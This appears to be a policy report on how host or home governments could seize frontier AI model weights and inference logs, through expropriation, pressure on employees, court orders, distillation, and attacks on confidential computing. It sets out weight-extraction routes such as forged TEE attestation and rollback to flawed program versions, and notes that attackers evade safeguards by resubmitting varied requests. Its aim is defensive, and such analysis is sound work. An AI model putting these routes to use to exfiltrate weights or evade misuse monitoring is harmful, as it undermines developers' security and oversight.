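In April 2023 President Putin signed a decree that lets Russia put the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. The federal property agency can then exercise the owner's rights, except the right to sell. Russia presented the decree as a response to seizures of Russian property abroad. Germany had put the German businesses of Gazprom and Rosneft under trusteeship in 2022, to protect its energy supply.

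Russia first took control of the local power companies owned by Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July 2023 it did the same to the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and replaced their managers. Carlsberg cancelled its Russian subsidiary's licences to make its brands, but could do little about the breweries. That November Russian police detained two of the subsidiary's managers. Danone and Carlsberg sold their Russian businesses to Russian buyers in 2024.

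Russia wanted functioning businesses and leverage over the countries whose companies owned them. It obtained the plants and the people who knew how to run them, but there is little public evidence that it sought secret technology. A brewery can keep producing beer after a dispute with its foreign parent, and a seized data centre could keep running a model if the weights on its machines were usable. Cancelling the software licence would make the service unlawful in the developer's view but would not stop it.

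### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's dispute in 2026 was with an American developer, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. He warned that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes the act as a 1950 law meant to boost production for the Korean War. It lets the president make companies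 accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Whether the president could use it to change the terms on which a company supplies an AI model is untested.

Hegseth chose the label, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated the company under two separate laws. Lawfare reported that the government had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

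Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The judge saw a contradiction in threatening to treat a company as essential to national security and then calling it a danger days later. The ruling changed less than it might have because the other designation remained. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes an official who said a week later that the company was still designated a supply chain risk.

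On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), explaining that the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why. On this reading, a supplier that can enforce limits on how its product works may be a risk even if it has no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant only deceptive, subversive acts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

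Nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon demanded the weights. It wanted to use the model without Anthropic's conditions, and it hardly needed the weights to do that. The California court found that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see the prompts. The restrictions existed only in a contract. Officials could not necessarily copy the weights, because contractors and cloud companies help run those systems. But a developer that agreed to a similar deployment for a foreign government would also have no technical means of stopping misuse.

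The Defense Production Act could also affect foreign developers. If a French developer rented machines in Virginia, the US government could try to make the cloud company prioritize government work on them. The government would gain computing capacity, but no right to the developer's weights.

### Threats against individual employees

A government can avoid the legal difficulties of seizing a company by threatening its employees. Before Russia's parliamentary elections of September 2021, the authorities wanted Apple and Google to remove an app made by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies refused for weeks, then removed it on the first day of voting. Google did so after officials threatened to imprison its local employees, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2021).

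According to a later Washington Post account quoted by the blog Global Nerdy, agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her she would go to prison unless the app was removed within 24 hours. Google reportedly moved her to a hotel, where she checked in under an assumed name.

Russia had also passed a law that July requiring foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open an office in the country. India's 2021 rules require large social media companies to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution. Such rules give regulators a local contact for ordinary business, but they also ensure that the government has someone within reach to arrest.

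Local employees are a weak point partly because of their access. A technician with an administrator's password may be able to copy files that the company's lawyers would fight for years to protect. The technician has a family in the country and may be unable to leave. A developer can reduce this danger by giving local staff no access to readable weights, but a government can still use the staff as hostages. The threat to the Moscow executive worked because colleagues outside Russia could remove the app. Similarly, if an approver in California can release a key, a host government might arrest the technician to pressure the approver into releasing it.

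A company is safer if none of its staff can comply with a government's demand for data, though this protects the data better than it protects the staff. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not produced messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it did not have them. Dzodan spent a night in jail before another judge released him. An employee in Myanmar could not have counted on independent courts to correct such a mistake so quickly. A developer that cannot release its weights locally should make that widely known before an official pressures an employee to hand them over.

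### An hour after taking the building

Suppose the host government in the example deployment declares an emergency at noon and sends police into the data centre. The state-linked owner opens the doors. By one o'clock the government has:

- the machines and their encrypted disks;
- the weights in the memory of any machine that is still running;
- any readable logs stored on the site;
- the technicians, with their badges, passwords and phones;
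- control of the building's power and network cables.

The government does not have the original weights, the second approver or a key service that runs in the United States. If a technician can already read a running machine's memory, there has been time to copy the weights. If not, the government has equipment from which a good laboratory may or may not be able to extract secrets.

The cloud company will try to cancel the technicians' passwords and shut down the machines from abroad. The police can prevent this by cutting the outside connection, but the machines may then be unable to fetch a decryption key if they restart. Cutting the power would be worse for the police, because it would erase the weights from memory and leave only the encrypted disks. Soldiers who behaved like those in Yangon could easily destroy the weights a ministry had sent them to seize. A government that had planned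 the operation with the building's owner would have a much better chance of getting them.

A government that seizes the machines might not need to copy the weights immediately. As long as the service keeps running and accepts local users, officials can query the model on the seized machines for hours or days, until something fails or needs approval from abroad.

### Compensation afterwards

International law does not forbid expropriation. Under most investment treaties, a state may take a foreign investor's property for a public purpose if it follows due process, does not discriminate and pays compensation, usually the market value just before the taking. An investor that receives too little can often bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of the state's own courts.

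The cloud company, which has buildings or machines in the country, would have a fairly conventional claim if an investment treaty covered it. The United States has no such treaty with the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though companies can sometimes invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one. The developer's position is weaker because, if it only rents capacity, a tribunal may decide that it has made no investment there.

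Copying is also hard to treat as expropriation, because tribunals generally ask whether the state has deprived the investor of substantially all the value of its investment. After a government copies a developer's weights, the developer still has them and can still sell its service elsewhere. The developer could argue that the host broke other treaty promises, such as fair treatment or protection of its property, but it would then have to prove how much money it lost because of the copy, which is hard when the government uses the copy in secret.

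US law gives more weight to the loss of secrecy but offers a similar remedy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about pesticide data that companies had submitted to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation. The Court recognised that disclosing a secret destroys the owner's right to it, but would not block the disclosure because the company could sue for money afterwards. A French developer whose weights the US government took in Virginia might likewise be unable to block the taking and have to sue for compensation.

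Compensation can take many years to arrive. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up the decade before. Russia's last challenge in the Dutch courts failed only in October 2025, and the shareholders were still trying to collect. An oil field keeps some of its value during such a dispute, but a model may be obsolete within a year or two, and a leaked copy is most dangerous while the model is new. A tribunal could also order the state to delete its copy, but nobody outside the government could check that it had not kept another.

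## Inference logs as a target

No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to hand over a commercial model's weights, but AI companies now receive legal demands for inference logs and related account data every week. Most come from investigators interested in one person, but newspapers suing OpenAI have obtained millions of conversations at once.

### What a log contains

A single exchange with a chatbot can leave several records. The main one holds the user's prompt, any attached files and the model's answer. If the model used tools, such as a web search or a program it ran, the log may also hold each request and its result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users usually see only a summary of it, but the full text exists on the machines that run the model, and the service may keep it for the next turn of the conversation. Besides account data,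 the service may also hold payment details and scores from classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that people trust ChatGPT with files, credentials and payment information, and use AI agents that act on their behalf. An official who found a password in a log could use it to open accounts not named in the original order, though many countries would require a separate order for that. An agent that sorts someone's inbox also leaves records of messages from people who have never used the service.

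### How long logs last

Businesses send requests to a model through an interface called an API. OpenAI's *Your data* describes the two kinds of record OpenAI keeps for API use. Abuse monitoring logs, which help it detect misuse, last up to 30 days by default. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file, and some of it lasts until the customer deletes it. Consumers' chats also stay until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then takes up to 30 days to remove them.

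Anthropic also normally deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. But if its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, it may keep the conversation for two years and the classifier scores for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agree to let it store them, without identifying details, for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?* Flagged conversations, probably the ones most likely to interest the police, are therefore among those kept longest.

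Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means that the developer does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. The developer's machines must still read each prompt to answer it, so an order to copy prompts as they arrive could defeat the arrangement. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps account and billing data, as well as images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. Its machines may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Outside tools that the model calls have their own retention rules.

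### Storage in the customer's country

OpenAI lets approved customers choose among ten regions for storing their content. It also runs models in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven regions, including India, the United Kingdom and Canada, it promises only to store content and may send prompts elsewhere for processing. It may send account data and usage statistics anywhere.

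Storing chats locally can expose them to a second government without protecting them from the first. If an American developer stores an Indian bank's chats in India, the US government can still demand them under the CLOUD Act, and the Indian government can also use section 69 of its Information Technology Act against whoever runs the storage. Cloud companies nonetheless often sell local storage as protection from foreign governments.

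India could already order an Indian bank to produce the chats itself, but the bank would then know about the order and could contest it. If the order goes to the storage company under a secrecy duty, the bank may never find out. The change is greater for customers from third countries. A Kenyan company that chose the Emirates as its region would put its records within reach of a government that previously had little claim to them.

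OpenAI's terms reduce this exposure. Customers who choose a region outside the United States must generally accept either zero retention or a setting that keeps their content out of the monitoring logs, so the data that remains in the country is mostly what they chose to save. Choosing the United Arab Emirates requires additional approval. The text models OpenAI lists for processing there are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, with none from its newer GPT-6 series.

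When a cloud company sells the model, the developer may not hold the logs. For instance, logs from Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service stay with Amazon, so a government would serve its order on Amazon, and the order would not appear in Anthropic's statistics.

### The newspapers' case against OpenAI

The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and are seeking chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI kept no logs for them.

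OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. For about four months, an American court had overridden the deletion settings of users in both Paris and Delhi, but the exemption the two sides negotiated covered only the users in Paris.

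The newspapers also wanted to read the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI, and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

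Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out Stein's reasons. He thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the newspapers could do with the material. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had supplied their data voluntarily and OpenAI had stored it lawfully. He also found no rule requiring the least burdensome method.

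OpenAI complied, with controls on copying and printing. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for failing to preserve evidence and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, according to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026). This is an allegation, not a finding, but it shows the risk of deleting records that a court may later want.

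The case is good evidence that ordinary courts will order a company to hand over conversations in bulk, mostly from people unconnected with the dispute. It is weaker evidence about demands from governments, because the newspapers had to argue in open court and accept limits on how they used the conversations, and an intelligence agency might not have to do either.

### Requests from police and governments

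In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The warrant sought the name, payment data and other conversations of whoever had entered those prompts. Police usually request the contents of a known account, but here they wanted the company to identify an account from its prompts, which it can do only if it keeps searchable logs.

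OpenAI's published counts have risen quickly since 2024. The latest are in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations or files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content thus rose about elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same half-year. It answered both of those for content and 7 of the 20 for account data. Authorities also asked it seven times to preserve data while they sought a proper order. These numbers are small for services with so many users. Google has reported more than 200,000 government requests in a half-year.

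The table omits national security orders because US law lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024. Either company could have received no orders or dozens in that time.

Neither company breaks its totals down by country, so it's unclear how many requests came from outside the United States. Even a breakdown might undercount foreign requests, because foreign police who want content often have to go through American authorities, and the developer may then receive an ordinary US warrant. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to count orders by member state, but it covers only some features of a chatbot.

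Logs can also reach foreign police without an order. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI contacted the Canadian police about the suspect's use of ChatGPT. It had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 but had not told the police then.

Companies send far more to the authorities voluntarily, or because a general law requires it, than in response to individual demands. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and Anthropic made 15,079. These reports went to NCMEC, the US clearing house that passes them to police.

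OpenAI promises to disclose user data to governments only in emergencies or under valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms. Anthropic tells users about a request unless it believes the law forbids this. These promises bind only the developers, not a cloud company or local firm that holds the same logs.

### How logs differ from weights

Inference logs fit existing law better than weights do. Police have long sought letters, phone records and emails, and chat logs are similar enough that police need no new statute to obtain them.

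A government that takes the weights harms the developer, and perhaps the public if the model is dangerous, whereas taking logs harms users, such as a journalist who asked for help with a leaked document or a company that pasted in its source code. A developer would spend a great deal to protect the weights, its most valuable asset, but has less reason to contest a demand for one user's chats. The user may not know there is a demand to contest.

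A developer can protect its logs by deleting them, since it can serve customers without them but not without the weights. It has to delete them before a demand arrives, because deleting records after a preservation order may be a crime. Laws may also require companies to keep some records. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, companies that use such systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Deleting logs also does not protect a developer from an assistance order to start recording.

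### Deleting logs and detecting misuse

The logs that expose users to governments also help developers catch criminals and spies. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even from most businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker can get around a model's safeguards by resubmitting the same request with small changes until one version gets through, and each attempt looks unremarkable alone. Espionage campaigns may also be spread over several sessions and accounts.

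Many customers objected to having their prompts stored for a month. Banks, hospitals and law firms have their own duties of confidentiality, and stored prompts are data that courts can demand and hackers can steal. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention. It accepted Anthropic's point that serious risks may emerge only over several interactions, so the companies disagree mainly about who should hold the data.

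OpenAI's and Anthropic's compromises have become quite similar. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically searches for patterns in content stored either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but do not see the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store the records in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and that sends warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from this autumn. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention.

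If customers held the encryption keys to their logs, a disclosure order to the developer would be much less useful, and a government would have to approach the customer, who would then know about the request. But the scanning software has to read the content, which is exposed while it does so unless special hardware hides it from the operator. The keys also protect little if the cloud company keeps them in the same country and can be ordered to use them. User-held keys also make safety monitoring weaker, because it depends on the customer to act on warnings. A bank will probably investigate a warning about a stolen password, but a customer running a spying operation won't investigate itself.

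A provider can also keep only flagged conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this on particular customers where it sees a severe risk. Most users' chats are then not archived, but the provider can miss a pattern that no single message reveals, and the archive identifies the users it considers suspicious.

These arrangements do little for ordinary consumers, whose chats both companies store by default. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was working on encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that OpenAI could not read them.

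Governments have their own interest in monitoring. The US government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to it, according to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW. A foreign customer could reasonably see 30 days of log retention as both a safety measure and a source of information for Washington.

For models served abroad, the best available option seems to be to keep logs only briefly and store them outside the host country. The developer can still look for patterns over a few weeks, and soldiers who enter the building will find little to read. Where local rules require storage in the country, the next best option is to encrypt the logs with keys that customers hold elsewhere.

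### Training an imitation from logs

A large set of logs also exposes the model itself to distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Given a prompt, the student predicts the teacher's answer piece by piece, and training adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. Distillation requires prompts and answers, which the logs contain, but not the teacher's weights.

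In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China, but its figures give an idea of how much data a serious imitator collects. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so 16 million is roughly ten minutes of its traffic. A government that seized a month of logs from a busy data centre could have more than enough data for distillation, without paying for queries or having its accounts banned. The logs would be less suited to training, however, because imitators choose prompts for the skills they want their model to learn, such as difficult programming, while ordinary users ask for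 things like recipes and cover letters.

Early imitations were mostly superficial. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought their answers were often as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the models hardly improved except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

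Student models do much better when they can learn from the teacher's reasoning. In 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, most of which included the written reasoning. One student, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek had selected examples with correct answers, and a government working from raw logs would have to make that selection itself.

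Someone training a model to imitate the original from its logs still needs a good model to start from, chips and skilled staff, and the resulting model may be weak on anything the logs rarely cover. Someone with the weights has the complete model at once and can generate any number of further examples from it, including its hidden reasoning. Logs are the closest substitute for the weights when they also include that reasoning, so a developer has good reason to keep it out of anything stored in the host country.

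## Technical measures that limit what can be handed over

The developer's best protection is to ensure that nobody in the host country can hand over the weights. Only people abroad can then decide to release them, and the host government can pressure those people only indirectly.

### Keeping the weights at home

The simplest measure is to keep the strongest models' weights in the developer's own country and serve foreign users over the network. A host government that raids the developer's local office will then find laptops and perhaps some logs, but not those weights. This needs no special hardware and works equally well against court orders and soldiers, but it doesn't protect the weights from the home government.

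The drawbacks mostly affect customers. An agent that calls a distant model 200 times in a row may take 20 seconds longer, and customers bound by data-residency rules cannot use the service. Others may not want the developer's home government to have access to all their prompts.

Bringing all of this work home would also worsen the power shortage that led developers to build abroad. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training once dominated spending on AI computing, but running finished models now seems to account for a growing share.

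A developer can compromise by running only its weaker or older models abroad. A host country that seized one would get a model that competitors may soon match, but customers there would have to settle for less capable models.

### How confidential computing works

To run a strong model abroad, a developer can use confidential computing, which keeps data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the machine is not meant to be able to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way:

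1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and puts the key on a key server, which releases it only under set conditions.
2. The developer sends the encrypted file to the host country, where the operator stores it.
3. When the service starts, the operator loads a program into the TEE. The hardware measures the program by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It also measures the operating system underneath.
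4. The hardware signs a report containing these fingerprints and a new public key that the TEE has just created. This is remote attestation.
5. The TEE sends the report to the key server through the operator's machines. They cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.
6. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key, so that only that TEE can read it, and sends it back.
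7. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model. Only the answers come out.

The program in the TEE can read the weights, so the developer has to be sure that it can't output them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the source code. If the build process is fully reproducible, each party can also compile the code and check that it gets the same program.

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had hackers, disloyal insiders and mutually distrustful companies in mind. But Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the same design would suit countries where the state might compel local staff to cooperate with its intelligence services.

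If the developer loses confidence in a site, it can remove the program from the approved list or disconnect the key server. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. But refusing keys does not affect a machine that has already loaded the weights.

The developer could close this gap by having the program erase the weights unless it receives new approval from home at set intervals, for example every hour. Police who cut the building's outside connection would then have an hour before the weights were erased. However, an ordinary network failure could also trigger the erasure, and the TEE would need a clock that the operator could not tamper with.

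### Where to put the key server

A key server run by the cloud company is the most convenient option, because it may already be able to check attestation reports. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. An attacker who took over the developer's cloud account might only need to edit the access policy to get the keys. In China, the keys of Apple's customers were in the same building as their data, which illustrates the danger of relying on a promise about who controls the keys.

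A developer can instead run the key server on its own machine in its home country, which is harder to build but puts the key beyond the operator's reach. A third option is to generate the key inside the trusted execution environment that runs the model and keep it there. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

RAND's requirement makes sense as a defense against theft, since the key never crosses a network. It works less well in a dispute with a host government, because the key would be in that government's territory and the developer could no longer withhold it. Running the key server in a separate trusted execution environment (TEE) in the developer's home country might be a good compromise.

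### Which chips support it, and at what cost

Confidential computing has to cover the accelerators as well as the main processor, because the weights are in the accelerators' memory while the model runs. NVIDIA's H100 was the first accelerator to support confidential computing, in 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between accelerators that share a model. NVIDIA is now shipping Vera Rubin, which combines 72 accelerators in a rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the whole system.

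When Jang surveyed the field in early 2026, NVIDIA's accelerators seemed to be the only ones with native support. AMD's relied on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no comparable on-chip memory encryption, although both companies protected the surrounding machines in other ways. Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and a model is only as safe as the least secure chip that holds it. A developer that required native support abroad would probably have to use NVIDIA's chips there.

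How much confidential computing slows a system depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, whereas standard software lost 30–40%. Training on eight accelerators slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they publish their configurations in detail, and NVIDIA reports a similarly small slowdown.

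Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the main processor sends instructions to the accelerator. With protection on, each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test, each step of text generation involved about 181 instructions. Sending them separately made a protected step take 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one. Sending them as a single bundle reduced the difference to 4%.

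The slowdown is greater with older hardware and less careful configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% less output on a single H100 with the protection on. A developer would need roughly a quarter more machines to compensate. On the related H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer prompts. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to do without the protection, at least on recent NVIDIA hardware.

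### When the host holds the machines

Without confidential computing, a host government that controlled the building and its staff could get the weights in several ways. An administrator might copy them from memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that in ordinary deployments the weights also cross unencrypted links inside the machine, where someone with physical access could intercept them.

Confidential computing should prevent a host administrator from reading model weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats its version protects against, including a host administrator reading memory and anyone with privileged access using the platform's normal controls to see the weights. The document excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through such things as timing), and a compromised administrator of the key-release system. NVIDIA's version also does not protect prompts that the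 application itself logs.

These exclusions matter because a host government can get physical access by ordering someone to provide it. They result partly from a commercial choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that TEE makers have moved towards faster designs, even if these are less resistant to physical attack. Cloud companies are supposed to make up for this by guarding their buildings, which helps only if the developer trusts whoever employs the guards.

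### Physical attacks on TEEs

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack, shown in October 2025, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and came partly from second-hand marketplaces. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes. Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

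Chuang and colleagues broke the latest TEEs in both Intel's and AMD's server processors. They extracted the secret key that signs attestation reports on a fully updated Intel machine, and could then sign a report for a machine with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running the work outside a TEE, because NVIDIA's system relies on the main processor.

This undermines the fourth step in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A key server in California relies solely on the signed report to verify what is running in the host country. If a government can forge the report, the server may send the key that decrypts the weights to the government's own computer.

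Intel told the researchers that it could not fix existing processors with an update. Both Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix.

Some users of trusted execution environments (TEEs) now check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or release keys only to particular processors in places they consider secure. These measures protect less against a host government than against someone running a server at home, because the government would be attacking an approved processor in an approved location.

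The protection these measures give depends largely on whether the developer knows that the government is seeking the weights. If police arrive openly, the developer can refuse to send any more keys to the site, which makes a forged report useless. If the government acts through a secret order to the operator, the developer may see only what looks like a normal request from an approved machine. Independent cameras and surprise inspections would make a secret attack riskier, but only if they reported to someone outside the country.

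It is less clear how easily a government could take the weights straight from a running accelerator. According to Jang, the H100 restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it. However, that memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap than a server's ordinary memory. In addition, the 2025 attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, whereas Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own. A developer would still be unwise to assume that a well-funded state laboratory would fail to extract the weights.

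### Compelled updates and orders to suppliers

A government could order the operator to install software that leaks the weights, rather than attack the hardware. If attestation works, this fails because the altered program has a different fingerprint, so the key server does not send it the decryption key.

An old version of the program may be more useful to the government than a new one. If the old version had a security flaw, the operator could load it, get the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore tell developers to withdraw approval from retired versions, especially those retired because of a flaw. The hardware's own software can also have flaws. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists one that Google found in February 2025, which allowed malicious low-level code to load on AMD processors while their TEE was in use.

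An order to the developer or its suppliers would be harder to stop. The developer's home government could try to make the developer approve a program that leaks the weights, though demanding the original weights would be easier. A government could also order a chip maker to sign malicious firmware or a false attestation report, which would resemble the FBI's demand to Apple in 2016.

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so the US government is best placed to make such demands. If a French developer rents machines in Virginia and keeps the key in Paris, the Paris key server relies on reports whose authenticity ultimately depends on American companies. No such order is publicly known, but outsiders might struggle to detect the effects of one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to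 inspect.

A host such as the United Arab Emirates has much less power over the chip makers. It could threaten their local business, but a chip maker that signed a false report would risk its reputation everywhere. For a US developer in the Emirates, physical attack therefore seems a greater danger than a corrupted update.

### The dispute over cloud companies and Claude

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that the companies that host Claude could take its weights. A senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could authorise an internal team to do it, he wrote, and the team would have almost unlimited access to the machines and could alter the records of who had entered the building. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its security policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams.

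Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Clinton and another Anthropic employee also pointed to the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The other employee disagreed but said he would press for clearer wording. He guessed, without being confident, that people at a cloud company who lacked authorised access would find it quite difficult to extract the weights.

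Another participant defended Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that none of its staff can reach customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that the hardware in today's data centres could not withstand someone with unlimited physical access.

NVIDIA's exclusions and the TEE.fail attack support Habryka's general point about physical access, but they do not show that anyone could take Claude's weights from a particular data centre. Nitro is good evidence that ordinary administrators cannot simply log in and copy them. Anthropic has not published enough about its arrangements to settle whether someone could take the weights.

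Much of the argument was about motive. Habryka thought it about 6% likely that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. His critics thought that was too high, because the theft would be a serious crime and could ruin the company. A government order changes this calculation, because an executive who complied would be obeying the law, and a secrecy duty might keep the customer from finding out.

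### Limiting what leaves over the network

Because weights are much larger than a model's answers, a developer can limit how fast data leaves the site, as Anthropic did in 2025. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second.

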